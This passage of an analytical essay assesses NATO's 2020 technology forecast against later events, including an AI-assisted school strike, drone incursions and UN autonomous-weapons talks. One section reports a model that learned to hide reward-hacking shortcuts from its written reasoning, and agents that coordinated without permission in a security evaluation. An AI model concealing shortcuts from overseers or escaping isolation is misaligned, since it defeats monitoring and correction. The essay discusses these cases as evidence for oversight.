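NATO defence ministers created a Data and AI Review Board in October 2022, and the board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. NATO said the standard would be ready by the end of that year and would turn the alliance's principles of responsible use into practical checks. But NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation as something to build. The 2020 forecast had correctly identified shared approval as a problem that would take a long time to solve. Even when a certificate shows that a developer followed good practice, it doesn't show that a tired crew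 will use the product well.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, and NATO had bought its own version a year earlier.

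Citing Reuters, Brian Hudson writes in his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The French technology site Developpez.com gives much the same list, without the staffing cuts, in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. AI gets more direct blame in both headlines than from the officials, who described it as one of several causes. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they count as a single account.

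EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so outsiders could not check either version. The company's denial and Bloomberg's account could both be true, because software can process old images as designed and still recommend the wrong building.

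David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His opinion is informed, but he is outside the inquiry. If he is right, Minab was closer to the arrangement that Reding and Eaton recommended, in which a machine advises and a person decides, than to a weapon choosing its own target. In that case, the person's approval did not prevent the error.

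The reported causes, poor data and people relying too heavily on a machine's output, match two of the failures they described. The pace of targeting may also have contributed. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school, since many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them long before, but it shows how much checking a faster targeting process requires. According to Erfan, the military was relying on Maven for work that had once taken human analysts hours, after cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians.

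*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That is one practitioner's view, but it comes from a country where people work with such weapons every day.

### Whether a machine's explanation is accurate

Reding and Eaton treated explainability largely as a matter of getting AI systems to explain themselves and getting companies to allow it. The first part is now easy, because many newer models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, and a supervisor can read it. The difficulty now is that this reasoning may leave out something the model did.

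Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In one training run, developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly, to the model's written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to leave shortcuts out of that reasoning. The number of shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

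This was one accident in one company's training, and Google cited it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It means that NATO could not approve a system just because its explanations look sensible, though it does not show that written explanations are useless. Testers would have to compare the explanations with what the system did.

Aberrant behaviour has also become easier to document. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together without permission during a security evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Reding and Eaton mostly pictured a single machine surprising its operator, but tests of one system at a time would miss coordination between agents.

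## Adversary use, and the ethical and legal concerns

Reding and Eaton examined each technology from the perspectives of NATO's own forces (BLUE in military shorthand) and its adversaries (RED), which range from states with comparable armed forces to terrorists and criminals. The RED assessments of data, AI and autonomy each take up less than a page. They are mostly inferences from what an opponent would gain, and rarely describe anything an opponent had already done.

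### What adversaries might do

Big data would let an adversary single out people and social groups and pressure them through diplomacy, information, military force or the economy. For example, an intelligence service could combine leaked bank records with social media posts to find soldiers in debt, then tailor its approach to each one.

Reding and Eaton also expected cyber attacks to become more covert as NATO's commanders came to depend on analytics. Quietly adding a few false ship positions to a system could do more harm than shutting it down, since staff would notice a shutdown and could switch to a backup. Officers who discover the false positions may stop trusting the true ones too. They would then have to check everything by hand and lose the speed the system was meant to provide.

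In the same assessment, Reding and Eaton make the much graver suggestion that processing huge volumes of sensor data could reveal submerged or camouflaged targets and leave US nuclear forces "highly destabilised". The United States relies on hidden submarines so that some of its nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack, and a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to use them early. Reding and Eaton cite a single source for their claim and give no date or probability. They do not mention that the same methods would also threaten Russian and Chinese submarines.

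The AI threat closest to being observed was the deep fake, a realistic synthetic recording of a person. Reding and Eaton expected opponents to imitate both friendly and enemy personnel over communication links and in broadcasts, and they described AI-made false stories as "a reality today". In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his troops to surrender. The forecast was right about the method, but the fake was crude and Zelensky quickly denied it, so it is weak evidence that such attacks work.

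Reding and Eaton also thought adversaries might automate the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, to act faster or to keep a weapon working after it lost contact with its operator. They link the idea to looser ethics and laws, but the war in Ukraine suggests that necessity matters at least as much. Jamming led Ukraine, a country NATO supports, to build drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

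Autonomous systems would make covert attacks easier to deny. As costs fall, non-state groups would also be able to afford these systems, and could use small drones to attack individuals or scatter chemical or radioactive material. States with forces similar to NATO's would gain the same benefits as the alliance and might cancel out its advantage.

Most of the hard evidence about a real competitor concerns investment. Reding and Eaton cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a survey in which 85% of Chinese companies were testing or using AI, compared with 51% in the United States. They add that a government with unrestricted access to its population's data has a clear advantage in training AI. This evidence covers China's means and ambitions but gives little indication of how its forces would fight.

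### The conjecture cards

Some of the uses that Reding and Eaton feared from opponents also appear on the conjecture cards, often with NATO as the apparent user. One AI card describes altering and imitating an adversary's communications in real time to destroy trust. An autonomy card describes taking over commercial drones for one's own purposes. Another describes weapons no larger than a fly that automatically attack chosen people or vehicles.

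Reding and Eaton include the cards because people need to understand how a technology might be used in a conflict before they can set policy or prepare defences. The cards are not meant as a guide to NATO's research. However, the AI appendix lists "weaponising information through AI", with deep fakes as the example, among the challenges researchers could apply AI to. It is unclear from the wording whether NATO would make the fakes or only defend against them.

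### The argument for researching countermeasures

The report's central argument rests on the premise that opponents have fewer legal and ethical limits, so they may field weapons that the allies refuse to use. The allies will still have to defend themselves against these weapons, and they cannot design a defence without understanding them. Reding and Eaton therefore conclude that members "must conduct appropriate S&T" (science and technology research) even in areas where law or ethics strictly limits what they may deploy.

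Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 gives the example of defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where research on medical protection has also helped against Ebola. The comparison with defences against AI and autonomous systems is only partly convincing. A vaccine can't be used as a weapon, but developers of software that detects deep fakes need good fakes to train it, and a team testing a defence against swarms needs a swarm. Their work therefore produces much of the weapon along with the defence.

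Reding and Eaton also warn that RED should not be seen as a simple mirror of BLUE, because opponents will exploit technology in their own ways. Yet all three RED assessments start from the assumption that adversaries will gain the same advantages as NATO. They are more useful where they describe different uses, such as deniable attacks or improvised bombs that learn to evade the usual countermeasures. Even the assumption that adversaries will face looser limits is mostly based on NATO's own forces with the restraints removed. It leaves out reasons an opponent might have for holding back, such as wanting weapons that its commanders can predict.

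The allies will have spent money on the wrong defence if they prepare for intelligent swarms and an opponent sends cheap decoys on preset routes.

Countermeasures research could also contribute to an arms race. A rival that sees NATO studying swarms cannot easily tell whether the alliance wants to defend against swarms or use them. The rival may speed up its own work, which gives NATO a reason to do more research. Reding and Eaton predict an "adversarial AI arms-race" and note that developers were already working on ways to defeat anti-drone defences. They do not ask whether the research they recommend would contribute to that race.

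The best reply is that restraint by NATO alone would not have stopped Russia or China. Some defences, such as digital signatures that prove a message is genuine, also pose little threat to anyone. The argument is convincing for that sort of work but weaker for research that requires a working copy of the weapon, which Reding and Eaton limit only with the word "appropriate".

### The 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities

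The clearest real example in the RED assessments is the attack of 14 September 2019 on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. Reding and Eaton attribute it to the Houthis, an armed movement based in Yemen, and use it to show that non-state groups had become capable of limited swarming.

That attribution was already doubtful when NATO published its report in March 2020. Two months earlier, Nichols (2020) had reported on a confidential UN report in *UN investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack*. USIP's *U.N. Report* quotes the investigators' finding that the weapons lacked the range to reach the sites from Houthi territory. The investigators also noted that the drones and cruise missiles had approached from the north, while Yemen lies to the south. The National adds that they doubted Yemen had developed and made such sophisticated weapons.

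The investigators did not name a culprit, because that was not their task. The United States and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. In a statement in Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020), the United States presented the UN findings as support for that view. Ruling out a launch from Houthi territory makes Iranian responsibility more likely but does not prove it.

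The attack therefore better illustrates the warning about deniable attacks, since the Houthis claimed a strike that someone else had probably launched. It does not show what a non-state group could do by itself. The same UN investigation contained stronger evidence of non-state use. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020) found that the Houthis continued and intensified their air attacks on Saudi Arabia for most of 2019, using a new type of drone and a new cruise missile.

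### The drones over Poland

Reding and Eaton wrote that existing countermeasures did not scale or adapt well to large numbers of small, cheap drones. NATO faced a limited test of this on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them, and most of the others crashed without being hit. Many were Gerberas, decoys made largely of foam and plywood that cost roughly $10,000 each, while a modern air-to-air missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

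Reding and Eaton expected swarms to favour NATO economically and countermeasures to mature by 2025. That year, NATO had to send F-35s against plywood drones over Poland, and it spent more than its adversary did.

The incursion is good evidence about cost, but it does not show what would happen if hundreds of drones arrived together. The 20 drones did not overwhelm the defence, and nobody was killed. Drones of this kind mostly follow preset routes instead of coordinating with one another, so they were not a swarm in the forecast's sense. Deniability did play a part. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate, Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and US President Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake.

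Two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, which brought more fighter jets and air defences to its eastern members. This improved coverage but did little to reduce the cost of shooting down drones. In November 2025 Poland and Romania began to deploy Merops, a US system that uses small AI-guided drones to destroy incoming ones for far less than an air-to-air missile costs. Reding and Eaton had listed interceptor swarms among the possible countermeasures in 2020. Their claim was right about the defences NATO had, but cheap interceptors give it a way to catch up.

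### Law, ethics and privacy

Reding and Eaton conclude that the legal and ethical challenges of new technology "can not be overstated", yet they discuss culture, ethics and law in only about two pages. They observe that law was falling behind technology and that few international agreements regulated it. They come closest to proposing general rules when they quote Anja Kaspersen, formerly of the World Economic Forum, who wanted to supplement laws with faster tools such as laboratory standards, certification and insurance.

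Reding and Eaton give less attention to differing rules of engagement, which they say the allies need to align before using autonomous systems together. If one country let a drone fire at any enemy radar it identified, while another required an officer to approve each shot, a joint mission would have to follow the stricter rule or divide the work. Reding and Eaton do not suggest how members should settle such a difference.

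People in Western countries generally resist their governments' use of personal data, but Reding and Eaton acknowledge that allied governments sometimes override privacy in the name of security. Some of their suggestions would add to the problem. They list population surveillance among the defence uses of social media, and suggest predicting security risks from people's contacts, online behaviour and location. They do not say whose data NATO could use, or how someone could challenge a wrong prediction.

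*Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* outlines a partial solution for sharing data between allies, in which each country keeps ownership and control of the data it shares within a coalition. It also calls for common policies on collecting, keeping and exchanging data, but does not specify their content.

Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040 says in half a sentence that arming small drones raises operational, policy and ethical challenges, but does not explain them. One likely problem is supervision. Commanders and lawyers can review a planned air strike, but a drone small enough for a soldier to carry moves the decision to kill much further down the chain of command.

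Reding and Eaton also mention "lawfare", by which they mean strategic legal action to limit the use of contested technologies. They give no example and do not say who would bring the cases, so the term could cover both a hostile state trying to delay a weapon and a citizens' group challenging one that is unlawful.

Reding and Eaton treat ethics mostly as a constraint on what NATO can field. For example, they blame "cultural resistance" for the slow military adoption of non-lethal weapons and cyber capabilities, without asking whether the resistance was justified. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticizes weak treatment of ethics, but this criticism only partly applies to the 2020 edition. Reding and Eaton identify many of the right problems, though they rarely work through them.

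### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, 19 months after the forecast. It commits members to six principles:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must use judgement and care, and a human must be clearly responsible.
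- Explainability and traceability: people must be able to understand and review a system to an appropriate degree.
- Reliability: each system needs well-defined uses, and developers must test its safety and security for those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers must try to minimise unintended bias in systems and data.

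The list closely resembles five principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted in February 2020, so it was probably based more on them than on the forecast. It gives the allies a shared vocabulary, which they lacked when Reding and Eaton were writing. But it does not specify how much human control a weapon needs, and each country still applies the principles through its own laws and procedures. Two allies could both accept "appropriate human-machine interaction" and still disagree about whether a drone may choose its own target.

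NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, after generative AI became widespread. It kept the six principles and paid more attention to hostile uses, including AI-generated disinformation that could influence elections or demoralise troops. Reding and Eaton had described a similar threat in their RED assessment of AI.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed binding rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to reach a legally binding agreement by 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including the NATO member Belgium, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules.

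The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a large group of countries had backed binding rules by midweek.

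Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions", and its legal force was undecided. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

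Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said about closed meetings. ABC News confirms the final wording. Løvold names the words that Russia rejected, but accuses the United States only in general terms of helping to weaken the text.

Even so, the talks complicate Reding and Eaton's contrast between restrained allies and less restrained opponents. Belgium wanted negotiations on limits, while activists accused both the United States, NATO's strongest member, and Russia of blocking stronger language.

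Løvold concludes that countries wanting stronger rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty binds only the countries that join, and they can leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all NATO members that border Russia, withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because of the threat they saw from Moscow.
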